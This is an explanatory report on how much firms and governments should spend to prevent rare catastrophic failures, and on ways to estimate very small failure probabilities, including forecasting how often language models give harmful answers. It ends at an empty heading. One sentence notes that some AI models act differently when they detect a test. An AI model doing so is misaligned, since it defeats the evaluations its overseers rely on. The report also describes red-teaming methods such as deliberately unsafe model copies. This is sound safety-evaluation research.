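The first two outcomes cancel out almost exactly and the third only makes her worse off, so she should refuse. But she would pay up to about $516,000, five times her expected loss, for insurance that covered the loss in full. She is very averse to risk, so she values insurance that removes the worst outcome and rejects a technique that makes it worse.

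This example is deliberately extreme, because the price takes nearly everything she would have left. A risk-averse owner with logarithmic utility and a small probability of loss will usually pay more for self-protection than a risk-neutral one, as long as the price is small compared with what she would have after the loss. So a firm can often treat its expected loss as a minimum when deciding what to spend, but it should check what it would have left if the technique failed.

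Market insurance can either strengthen or weaken the case for self-protection. A fair premium falls when the policyholder lowers the probability of a loss, according to Healthcare Economist's summary of Ehrlich and Becker's paper. For a firm that insures itself against a 1-in-500 annual chance of losing $2bn, the fair premium is about $4m a year. If the firm halves the chance and the insurer can see this, the premium falls to about $2m. A technique that costs $1.5m a year then pays for itself every year, even if no failure would have occurred. But if the insurer can't observe the firm's efforts, the premium stays the same and the firm has little reason to make them, a problem economists call moral hazard.

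### Losses that can end the organisation

Risk-neutral calculations leave out the possibility that a loss larger than a firm's capital will put it out of business. Suppose a firm saves $5m a year by going without a safeguard, but accepts a 1% yearly chance of a $400m loss. Its expected gain is $1m a year. A very large company could accept a hundred such risks in different divisions, and the savings would probably cover the losses. A company with $100m would have to stop trading the first time the loss happened, and would collect no more savings. The chance of this happening within a century is 63%.

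Limited liability, by contrast, reduces how much a company's owners will pay to lower the risk. The owners of a company worth $1bn can lose at most $1bn, so if a failure costs $2bn, other people bear the other $1bn. Lowering the yearly probability of that failure by 0.001 is worth $2m to everyone together but only $1m to the owners. If the owners care only about their own expected loss, they will turn down a technique that achieves this for $1.5m.

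In *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, Carfora and Orlando (2024) conclude that firms shouldn't decide on the expected net benefit alone, and recommend adding measures of the worst case. One way is to set a maximum acceptable probability of ruin and look for the cheapest way to stay below it. European rules, for example, require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but a 1-in-200 year. Such a limit is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how far a loss would exceed the firm's capital. A firm with a 1-in-500 chance of a ruinous loss already meets a 1-in-200 standard, whether the loss is slightly more than its capital or ten times as much.

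In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts take the meaning of this phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a precaution that costs slightly more than its benefit is still compulsory. The employer has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

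The law sets no fixed ratio of costs to benefits. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, refers to evidence given at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. That evidence suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

If the harm in the example at the start of this report were deaths and injuries, then with a factor of two, the firm would have to buy the $1.5m technique even if it saved only $1m a year. The firm would therefore make the same decision whether the yearly chance of the severe failure was 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000.

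The gross disproportion rule therefore protects people when the risk is underestimated. But an employer that spends $2 to prevent $1 of harm might have prevented more harm by spending the money on something else. The rule doesn't apply to purely financial losses, so it would not have required anything of Knight Capital.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates what share of national income a country should spend to make it less likely that AI kills everyone. He counts only people now alive and values each life at about $10m, the figure US government agencies use. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

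Jones assumes that some of the risk is unavoidable, and that each extra dollar removes a constant percentage of whatever avoidable risk remains. These are his main inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of this risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
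| Value of a life | $10m | $5m–$15m |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

The best level of spending in the model, with the baseline inputs, is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 5.9% if spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if one future generation as large as the present one also counts. Jones then drew the inputs at random from their ranges 10 million times, and the average result was 8.1% of GDP. The best level was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but it was zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little.

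In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that 1% of US GDP would be more than $310bn a year. Jones told him he could not give an exact number, but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The percentages in Jones's March 2025 draft look much too high, even if one accepts all his inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and, in the model, lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life at $7.5m by the time the danger arrives, because people will then have fewer years left, so this reduction is worth about $25,000 a person. Paying $134,000 for it would violate the marginal rule.

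The error seems to come from mixing units. The draft measures the value of a life in years of income, but compares ten years of spending with one year's income. Its test for whether to spend anything multiplies how well spending works (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of removing all the avoidable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). The result is 3, and any result above 1 justifies some spending. But ten years of spending costs ten times as much as one, so the number of years should cancel out. The result is then 0.3, and the best spending at the baseline is zero. For any spending to be worthwhile, spending a full year's GDP would have to remove about four fifths of the avoidable risk, instead of half.

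This correction doesn't show that countries should spend nothing on AI risk. In Jones's baseline, removing half of the avoidable risk costs about $31 trillion, which is quite pessimistic. If 1% of that sum were enough, optimal spending in the corrected model would be roughly 0.5% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $170bn a year in the United States. The result depends overwhelmingly on how well mitigation works. Jones had no data on this, so he drew it from almost the whole range of possible values.

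Even that range leaves out the possibility that spending does harm, because Jones's model assumes that spending is at worst useless. In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a commenter points out that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and worries that $100bn a year might do net harm.

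### Can a tiny chance of a huge loss justify anything?

A large enough loss can outweigh any small probability in a calculation of expected cost. Someone who wants money for a safeguard can always describe a worse disaster. If the imagined loss grows a thousandfold and its probability falls only a hundredfold, the expected cost rises tenfold, which strengthens the case for spending even though the supporting evidence has probably become weaker.

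The economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical version of this problem in a 2009 paper on climate change. He assumed that people have too little data to be sure how widely future outcomes might vary, and that this uncertainty gives the worst outcomes a heavy tail. He also assumed, as Jones does, that money becomes much more valuable to people as they get poorer. In Jones's version, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable.

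Suppose consumption is a thousandth as likely to halve ten times as it is to halve once. An extra dollar would be worth about 262,000 times as much in the deeper disaster, so that disaster adds about 262 times as much to the expected value of a dollar held in reserve. Still deeper disasters add even more, and the sum has no limit. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that people should give up almost everything they have now to ensure they have something left in the worst case.

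Weitzman did not recommend this. He noted that a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be makes the amount worth paying finite, but that the amount then depends heavily on the limit. Wheatley and colleagues had the same difficulty with nuclear accidents.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If it did, people would pay any price to avoid the slightest chance of the worst outcome, but they accept such chances when they cross roads and drive cars. Robert Pindyck showed that with a cap on that value, an ordinary tail can sometimes justify as much spending as a heavy one. He and Ian Martin argued in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that society can't consider each catastrophe separately, because paying to avert one leaves less money for the others. It may therefore be right not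 to avert some, even though each would be worth averting by itself.

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, made a more practical objection in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They argued that US officials had focused on the worst attacks they could imagine without asking how likely they were. Annual spending on domestic security had risen by about $75bn since the attacks of September 2001. Mueller and Stewart assumed that this extra spending lowered the risk by 45%, and considered attacks that would each cause $100m of damage, like the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010. The extra spending would be justified only if there would otherwise be at least 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

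Their method is useful because it shows what one would have to believe for the spending to break even, but the answer depends on which attack one considers. Extra spending that also lowered the chance of a $5 trillion nuclear attack by 45% would break even if such an attack would otherwise happen once in 30 years. That is still a high rate for an event that has never happened, but it is far more open to debate than a rate of four car bombs a day.

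Stewart and Mueller's earlier work on aircraft hijacking shows why the size of a disaster isn't enough to decide which safety measures are worth buying. They estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved and armed air marshals about $180m, though both protect against the same attack. If a life is valued at $10m, the doors are well worth the money and the marshals are not. A supporter of the marshals could make the attack sound worse, but this would strengthen the case for the doors just as much, so the doors would still be the better purchase.

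The break-even rule partly addresses the small-probability objection because it multiplies the loss by how much a technique lowers the probability of the disaster, not by the probability itself. Someone who proposes a safeguard therefore has to explain how it would work and give some reason to think it lowers the risk by a stated amount. If their only argument is that the disaster would be terrible, they have not estimated that reduction.

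Some people would go further and ignore every probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million a year. This would stop the most extreme arguments, but the result depends on how a firm divides up its risks. A firm with 1,000 hazards, each with a yearly chance of just under one in a million, would ignore all of them, although the chance that at least one will happen in a given year is about 1 in 1,000. If it listed them as a single hazard, it could not ignore them.

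## How can the chance of a failure that has hardly ever happened be estimated?

The break-even rule requires a probability of failure, and the most direct way to estimate it is to run the system many times and count the failures. Even a count of zero gives an upper bound. If trials are independent and each has a probability *p* of failing, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

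A thousand trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. To claim a rate below one in ten million, a tester needs about 30 million trials with no failures, or about 47 million with one. The firm in the worked example breaks even when the yearly chance of the severe failure is 1 in 667. Showing that the chance is lower would take about 2,000 failure-free years, pooled from many similar firms.

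The rule holds only if the trials are independent. A tester may learn little more from ten thousand slight variations of the same test than from one. The trials also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when the dangerous conditions are rare. Knight Capital's servers had carried the unused Power Peg code for nine years without a disaster, but those years were no evidence of what would happen once a new kind of order reached it. Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, which also breaks the assumption that trials resemble real use.

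The system must also stay the same, so in principle every new release restarts the count. Finally, the tester has to recognise each failure. If the tester misses half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### The limits of testing

Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one system running day and night. Ten thousand copies would still need 34 years.

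In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, also need far too much testing. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But showing that they are independent at such low rates would require testing for joint failures, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

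Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which updates an initial belief about the failure rate as evidence arrives. Someone who starts with almost no opinion about that rate and sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 1% chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

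Despite these results, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and the company would replace the cars and their software many times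 in that period.

### Evidence other than clean tests

Crashes that cause injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock's fleet could pass the equivalent test for injuries in about two months. Near misses are also more common than severe failures, so their rate can be estimated sooner. The yearly chance of a severe failure equals the number of near misses per year times the share of them that would become severe failures. If 200 firms have a total of 20 near misses a year, and one near miss in 50 would become a disaster, each firm's yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 500.

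Another year of data would improve the count of 20, but the 1 in 50 is much harder to estimate. If it is really 1 in 500, the firm's risk is only 1 in 5,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates this share separately for each incident at a reactor. Its analysts take what went wrong as given and work out the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. An incident counts as a precursor if it had at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage.

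Near misses are good evidence only when they have the same causes as the severe failures. The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that they do, since the typical event cost less after Three Mile Island but the distribution of costs had a heavier tail. The number of recorded near misses also depends on reporting, so a firm that encourages its staff to report problems will look more dangerous than one that does not. Insurers avoid some of these problems by collecting claims from many firms, although they see only the events that cost money.

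A fault tree breaks a severe failure into smaller ones that are common enough to measure. Suppose a firm like Knight misses a server in 1 in 200 releases, nobody notices in 1 in 10 of those cases, the old code is dangerous 1 time in 100, and the automatic limit fails half the time. Multiplying these chances gives a 1 in 400,000 chance of disaster per release, or 1 in 800 per year if the firm makes 500 releases a year.

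The analyst has to estimate each probability in the chain assuming the earlier failures have happened, because a rushed technician is more likely to miss a server on a day when colleagues are too busy to check. The tree also leaves out anything the analyst did not think of, so an analyst at Knight would have had to know that Power Peg was still on the servers to include it.

The best-known fault-tree study, the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five had melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about 1 meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, seven times the estimated rate. The comparison is rough, because the study covered two American designs and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns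 at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima as one meltdown still gives about 1 per 4,800 reactor-years.

Engineers can need fewer tests when they already have good reason to trust a design. Suppose they think a program is equally likely to be sound, with a failure rate of one in ten million, or flawed, with a rate of one in 10,000. A flawed program would almost never pass 100,000 tests without failing. If this one does, its expected failure rate is close to one in ten million. The rule of three would require 300 times as many tests to support that figure.

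But that conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the program is either sound or flawed, with nothing in between. If the engineers also allow a 10% chance that the true failure rate is one in a million, the same clean tests leave an expected rate of about 2.5 in ten million, because a program with that failure rate is almost as likely as a sound one to pass all 100,000 tests. Littlewood and Strigini concluded more generally that people can be confident in extreme reliability after testing only if they were nearly that confident before it began.

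When firms have no data on a failure, they ask experts. During the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The engineers were nearly right, but a thousandfold disagreement would have been little help to anyone setting a budget in 1985. Experts also get few chances to check their estimates of rare failures against what happens.

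### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

Language models provide evidence about rare failures that aircraft and reactors don't. A model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Even if a query has never yet produced a failure, developers can estimate how likely it is to do so by repeating it thousands of times or, sometimes, by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly.

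Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a forecasting method on this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. (The lead researcher, Erik Jones, is not the economist whose model of AI risk appears above.) Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A company that tests 1,000 queries but will receive 100,000 needs to know how much higher the highest elicitation probability will be among the 100,000 than among the 1,000 it tested.

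One possible method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. For many distributions, −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) follows a power law in *n*, so it shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 query has 10^−4. Then −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the one-in-10,000 query will have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460, and the one-in-100,000 query about 1 in 60. Jones and colleagues fit this power law to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extrapolate to larger *n*.

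They tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts for the single worst query were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a lognormal curve to all the queries, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

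The average error was 50-fold, but 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually fairly good but sometimes useless, and a developer cannot tell which from the forecast itself. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

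Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. This chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, 100,000 queries with a 1-in-100,000 chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

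To save compute, most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 full answers per query and checked them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. Their estimates for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. This test was easier in one respect, because the failures were common enough to appear in a few hundred samples.

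The method assumes that the queries in testing and deployment come from the same source. Attackers change their queries when the old ones fail, which Jones and colleagues did not study. They also did not check forecasts for deployments more than about a thousand times larger than the test set, but a popular service receives billions of queries a day.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

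Wu and Hilton (2024), of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, studied a different problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They specified exactly how inputs were drawn at random, then asked how often an input would make the model choose one particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. The model always chose the token it ranked highest, so only the inputs were random.

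They used three very small language models and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each kind of text. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero. The measured probabilities of the rarest tokens are also rough, since a one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

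Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distorted source where the rare output is common and then corrects for the distortion. Suppose the output appears only when the input contains a certain word, which happens once in a million inputs. A distorted source might include that word half the time. Each hit then counts as two millionths instead of one, so the average comes out at the true rate of one in a million. Finding the right distortion is difficult. Wu and Hilton searched for it using the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output.

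Their other approach records the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token, and extrapolates from them without looking for failures. The better version splits each of the 65,536 activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This works if the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

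Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method. A simple bell-curve extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Wu and Hilton still thought the methods that use activations were worth improving, because importance sampling does not work when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. Their example is a program that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate by treating hashes as random.

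The comparison also had a serious weakness. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero, and the recombination method gave estimates that were too high.

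Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the failure in stages, each common enough to measure. If each of nine stages has a one-in-ten chance of following the one before, the chance of the failure is one in a billion. The method's estimates were more accurate on average than those of the recombination method, but more scattered. It generally scored better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, but it scored worse when underestimates were penalised heavily.

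### Methods from 2026

Several groups have since moved from single tokens to whole answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models and showed how misleading a single answer can be. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each request once with its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

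To avoid taking 10,000 samples each time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, which they made by adjusting its activations. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. But each estimate applied only to the exact wording of a request. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a chance of just under one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance after an innocent rewording. A developer therefore has to test many phrasings and forecast from them, as Jones and colleagues did. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst of the remaining 70%, and the predictions were reliable.

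Their method needs some examples of the failure, which may not exist. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead retrain a copy of the model to make the failure more likely, using a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. They tested this on more than 300 artificial events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on the small model GPT-2, 128 samples from the retrained copy gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs. That is impressive accuracy at such low probabilities. However, the larger of the two models they tested has only 2.6 billion parameters, and somebody still has to define the failure and write a suitable score.

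These methods need access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used only the models' outputs to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would give excessively long answers. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, which makes it possible to compare models, but they warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

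*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays real past conversations using a new model before its release and counts the unwanted answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tested this on about 1.3 million conversations, and that for GPT-5.4 it fixed its predictions before looking at any data from after the release. According to AlgeriaTech, a trade publication, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by about 10, and the method cannot reliably detect behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 5,000 times a day.

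OpenAI's method is by far the closest to real use, but the research methods can estimate much lower probabilities. So far nobody has shown both advantages for the same model. All of these methods estimate the chance of a bad output, while the break-even rule requires the chance of a loss. If one harmful answer in a million leads to a disaster, a firm that knows exactly how often the model gives harmful answers must still estimate that one-in-a-million rate some other way.

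### When a better estimate is worth paying for

The firm in the worked example can pay $1.5m a year to halve the chance of a $2bn failure. It assumed a yearly chance of 1 in 500, but many of the estimates above could be wrong by a factor of ten.

| True yearly chance | Expected saving per year | Net gain from buying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $20m | $18.5m |
| 1 in 500 | $2m | $0.5m |
| 1 in 5,000 | $0.2m | −$1.3m |

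Turning down the technique when the chance of failure is 1 in 50 costs the firm fourteen times as much as buying it when the chance is 1 in 5,000. If those were the only two possibilities, the firm should buy the technique as long as it gave the 1 in 50 figure a probability of at least 7%. It would also have reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate the chance, like the recombination method in Parulekar and Liu's test.

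If all three chances in the table are equally likely, the firm should average the probabilities themselves. The average is 1 in 135, much higher than the middle value of 1 in 500, and at that average buying the technique gains an expected $5.9m a year. A perfect study of the risk would change the firm's decision only if the chance turned out to be 1 in 5,000. The firm would then cancel and save $1.3m a year. The probability of that result is one in three, so the study is worth about $0.43m a year.

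Suppose the study takes one year and the technique would be useful for ten years. If the firm waits for the result before buying, it gives up $5.9m in the first year to gain at most $3.9m over the other nine. It should buy the technique now, and also commission the study if the study costs less than $3.9m.

The order reverses when the firm thinks the risk is slightly too low to justify the technique. Suppose it thinks 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000 are equally likely and has ruled out 1 in 50. Buying the technique now would save an average of $1.1m a year but cost $1.5m a year. A perfect study has a 50% chance of showing that the risk is 1 in 500, in which case the technique would gain the firm $0.5m a year. Over nine years, that chance is worth $2.25m on average. Paying $1m for the study is therefore better than buying the technique now or doing nothing.

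A real study would be imperfect, but it wouldn't need to be very precise to distinguish between these two possibilities. If the chance of a severe failure at a firm is 1 in 500 a year, there is a 5% probability that 1,500 years of records pooled from similar firms would contain none. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, that probability is 74%. Two hundred firms could assemble such a record from their last seven and a half years.

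Telling a chance of 1 in 500 from the break-even point of 1 in 667 is far harder. To measure the chance to within 25%, the firms would need to observe about 60 severe failures, which would take some 30,000 years of pooled experience. But the firm has much less to gain from that precision, because paying for the technique neither saves nor loses it much when the true chance is close to break-even.

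## Why is a shared technique underfunded, and what happens when it fails?

Firms that pool their records of failures can also share the cost of preventing them. Suppose a weaker technique costs $1.2m a year to develop and maintain, plus $0.3m a year for each firm that runs it. It lowers a firm's yearly chance of the $2bn failure from 1 in 500 to 1 in 667, half the improvement in the worked example. This cuts each firm's expected loss by $1m a year.

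| Firms sharing the cost | Each firm's share of development | Cost of running it | Total per firm | Net gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.2m | $0.3m | $1.5m | −$0.5m |
| 2 | $0.6m | $0.3m | $0.9m | $0.1m |
| 5 | $0.24m | $0.3m | $0.54m | $0.46m |
| 10 | $0.12m | $0.3m | $0.42m | $0.58m |

No firm would fund the technique alone, but ten firms that share it gain $5.8m a year between them.

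If one of the ten firms stops contributing but keeps using the technique, its gain rises from $0.58m to $0.7m a year, and the other nine each pay about $13,000 more. Economists call this free-riding. The other nine have the same temptation, and contributors can keep dropping out until only two are left. Those two then gain $0.1m each a year, while the eight free-riders gain $0.7m each. The arrangement is stable because the technique would end if either of the two left, but every firm would rather be one of the eight. If they all wait for another firm to start, none will, because a firm that starts alone loses $0.5m a year.

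The developers could let only paying firms use the technique. This works for a licensed product but not for a method that anyone can read about and copy. Charging a fee also excludes some users who would benefit. A smaller firm that would save only $0.35m a year gains $0.05m if it pays just the $0.30m running cost, but it would turn the technique down if the fee raised its total cost to $0.42m.

Free-riding also reduces spending on a technique that does get funded. Take the earlier case in which spending *z* million dollars cuts a firm's expected loss to 4/(*z* + 1) million. One firm should spend $1m. If ten firms all benefit from the same spending, their combined expected loss is 40/(*z* + 1) million, and the best amount is √40 − 1, or about $5.3m. But after the first $1m, another dollar saves any single firm less than a dollar. Without an agreement, spending therefore stays at $1m, and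 the ten firms' expected losses and spending total $21m a year instead of $11.6m.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

How serious the free-riding is depends on how the participants' efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three cases, using the example of walls that defend a city. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of all the builders' work. In the weakest-link case, safety depends on the wall's lowest point, because attackers will cross there. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

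Varian finds that in the total-effort case, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. Total effort is always too low, and sometimes the wrong participant makes it, because the one with the most at stake may not have the lowest costs. The best-shot case has the same outcome. Real groups are rarely this extreme, because the result depends on Varian's assumption that each participant's hundredth hour of effort costs no more than the first.

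In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful participant. The highest level of safety the group can sustain is the level preferred by the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. If the participants are identical, this level is also best for the group, so the technique need not be underfunded, although they can get stuck at a lower level if each expects little of the others. If they differ, a larger group is more likely to include somebody for whom safety is expensive, so the system becomes less reliable as the group grows. When safety depends on total effort instead, reliability rises with group size, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who can provide safety cheaply.

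A testing tool or a framework for proofs is close to the best-shot case, since one good version can serve everyone. Searching shared code for bugs is closer to total effort, because each extra hour of review may find another bug. Techniques that every organisation has to apply for itself fit the weakest-link case if one organisation's lapse harms the rest. For example, a company's filter that blocks requests for help making a weapon does little to protect the public if someone it refuses can get the answer from a competitor's model.

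The legal remedy also differs between the total-effort and weakest-link cases. Varian shows that with total effort, a court or regulator can get the right result by fining the participant who could have prevented the failure most cheaply an amount equal to everyone else's losses. In the weakest-link case, several participants have to take care at once, but a participant who expects full compensation has no reason to. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, which sets a standard of care and makes only those who fall below it pay.

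### Interdependent security

A firm can also be exposed to other firms' failures. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag transferred from another airline. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) use this problem to explain why firms may neglect a precaution that would pay for itself.

In their example, there are two airlines. One that doesn't screen its luggage has a 10% chance of losing an aircraft to a bomb in its own bags. It also has a 20% chance of passing on a bag that blows up the other airline's aircraft. An explosion costs 1,000, and screening, which removes the risk from an airline's own bags completely, costs 95. An airline's expected cost depends on what both of them do:

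| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 95 | 295 |
| This airline does not | 100 | 280 |

Screening bags lowers an airline's expected losses by 100 if the other airline also screens, but only by 80 if the other doesn't, because an unscreened bag transferred from that airline could still destroy the aircraft. If screening costs 95, each airline is therefore better off screening only if the other does. When both screen or neither does, neither airline gains by changing its choice alone, but their costs are almost three times as high when neither screens.

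An airline has more reason to pay for screening when others already do, unlike a firm that can free-ride on a shared tool, so a little well-placed pressure can change what everyone does. A tax of slightly more than 15 on any airline that doesn't screen would make screening the better choice whatever the other airline did. An industry association could do the same by telling its members to refuse bags from airlines that don't screen. In a more general model, Heal and Kunreuther look for the smallest group whose investment would lead all the others to invest. With two identical airlines and a screening price of 95, investment by one airline would lead the other to invest.

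If screening cost more than 100, neither airline would screen voluntarily, and persuading one to do so would no longer help. Both would still be better off if both screened, as long as the cost stayed below 280.

Kunreuther and Heal also consider computer networks, where an attacker who gets into one machine can often reach all the rest. In a group of ten airlines, the dangerous bags from unprotected airlines are spread among the others, so screening is still worth about 82 to an airline that does it alone. With the same probabilities, protecting one computer in a network of ten is worth only about 13 when the other nine are unprotected, and this value approaches zero as the network grows. A safeguard for connected systems may therefore look useless to every organisation that tries it alone and still be well worth adopting together.

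In the model, the airlines are identical, choose only once, and either screen or don't. Airlines with different costs can settle into an outcome where some screen and others never do.

### One AI provider and many customers

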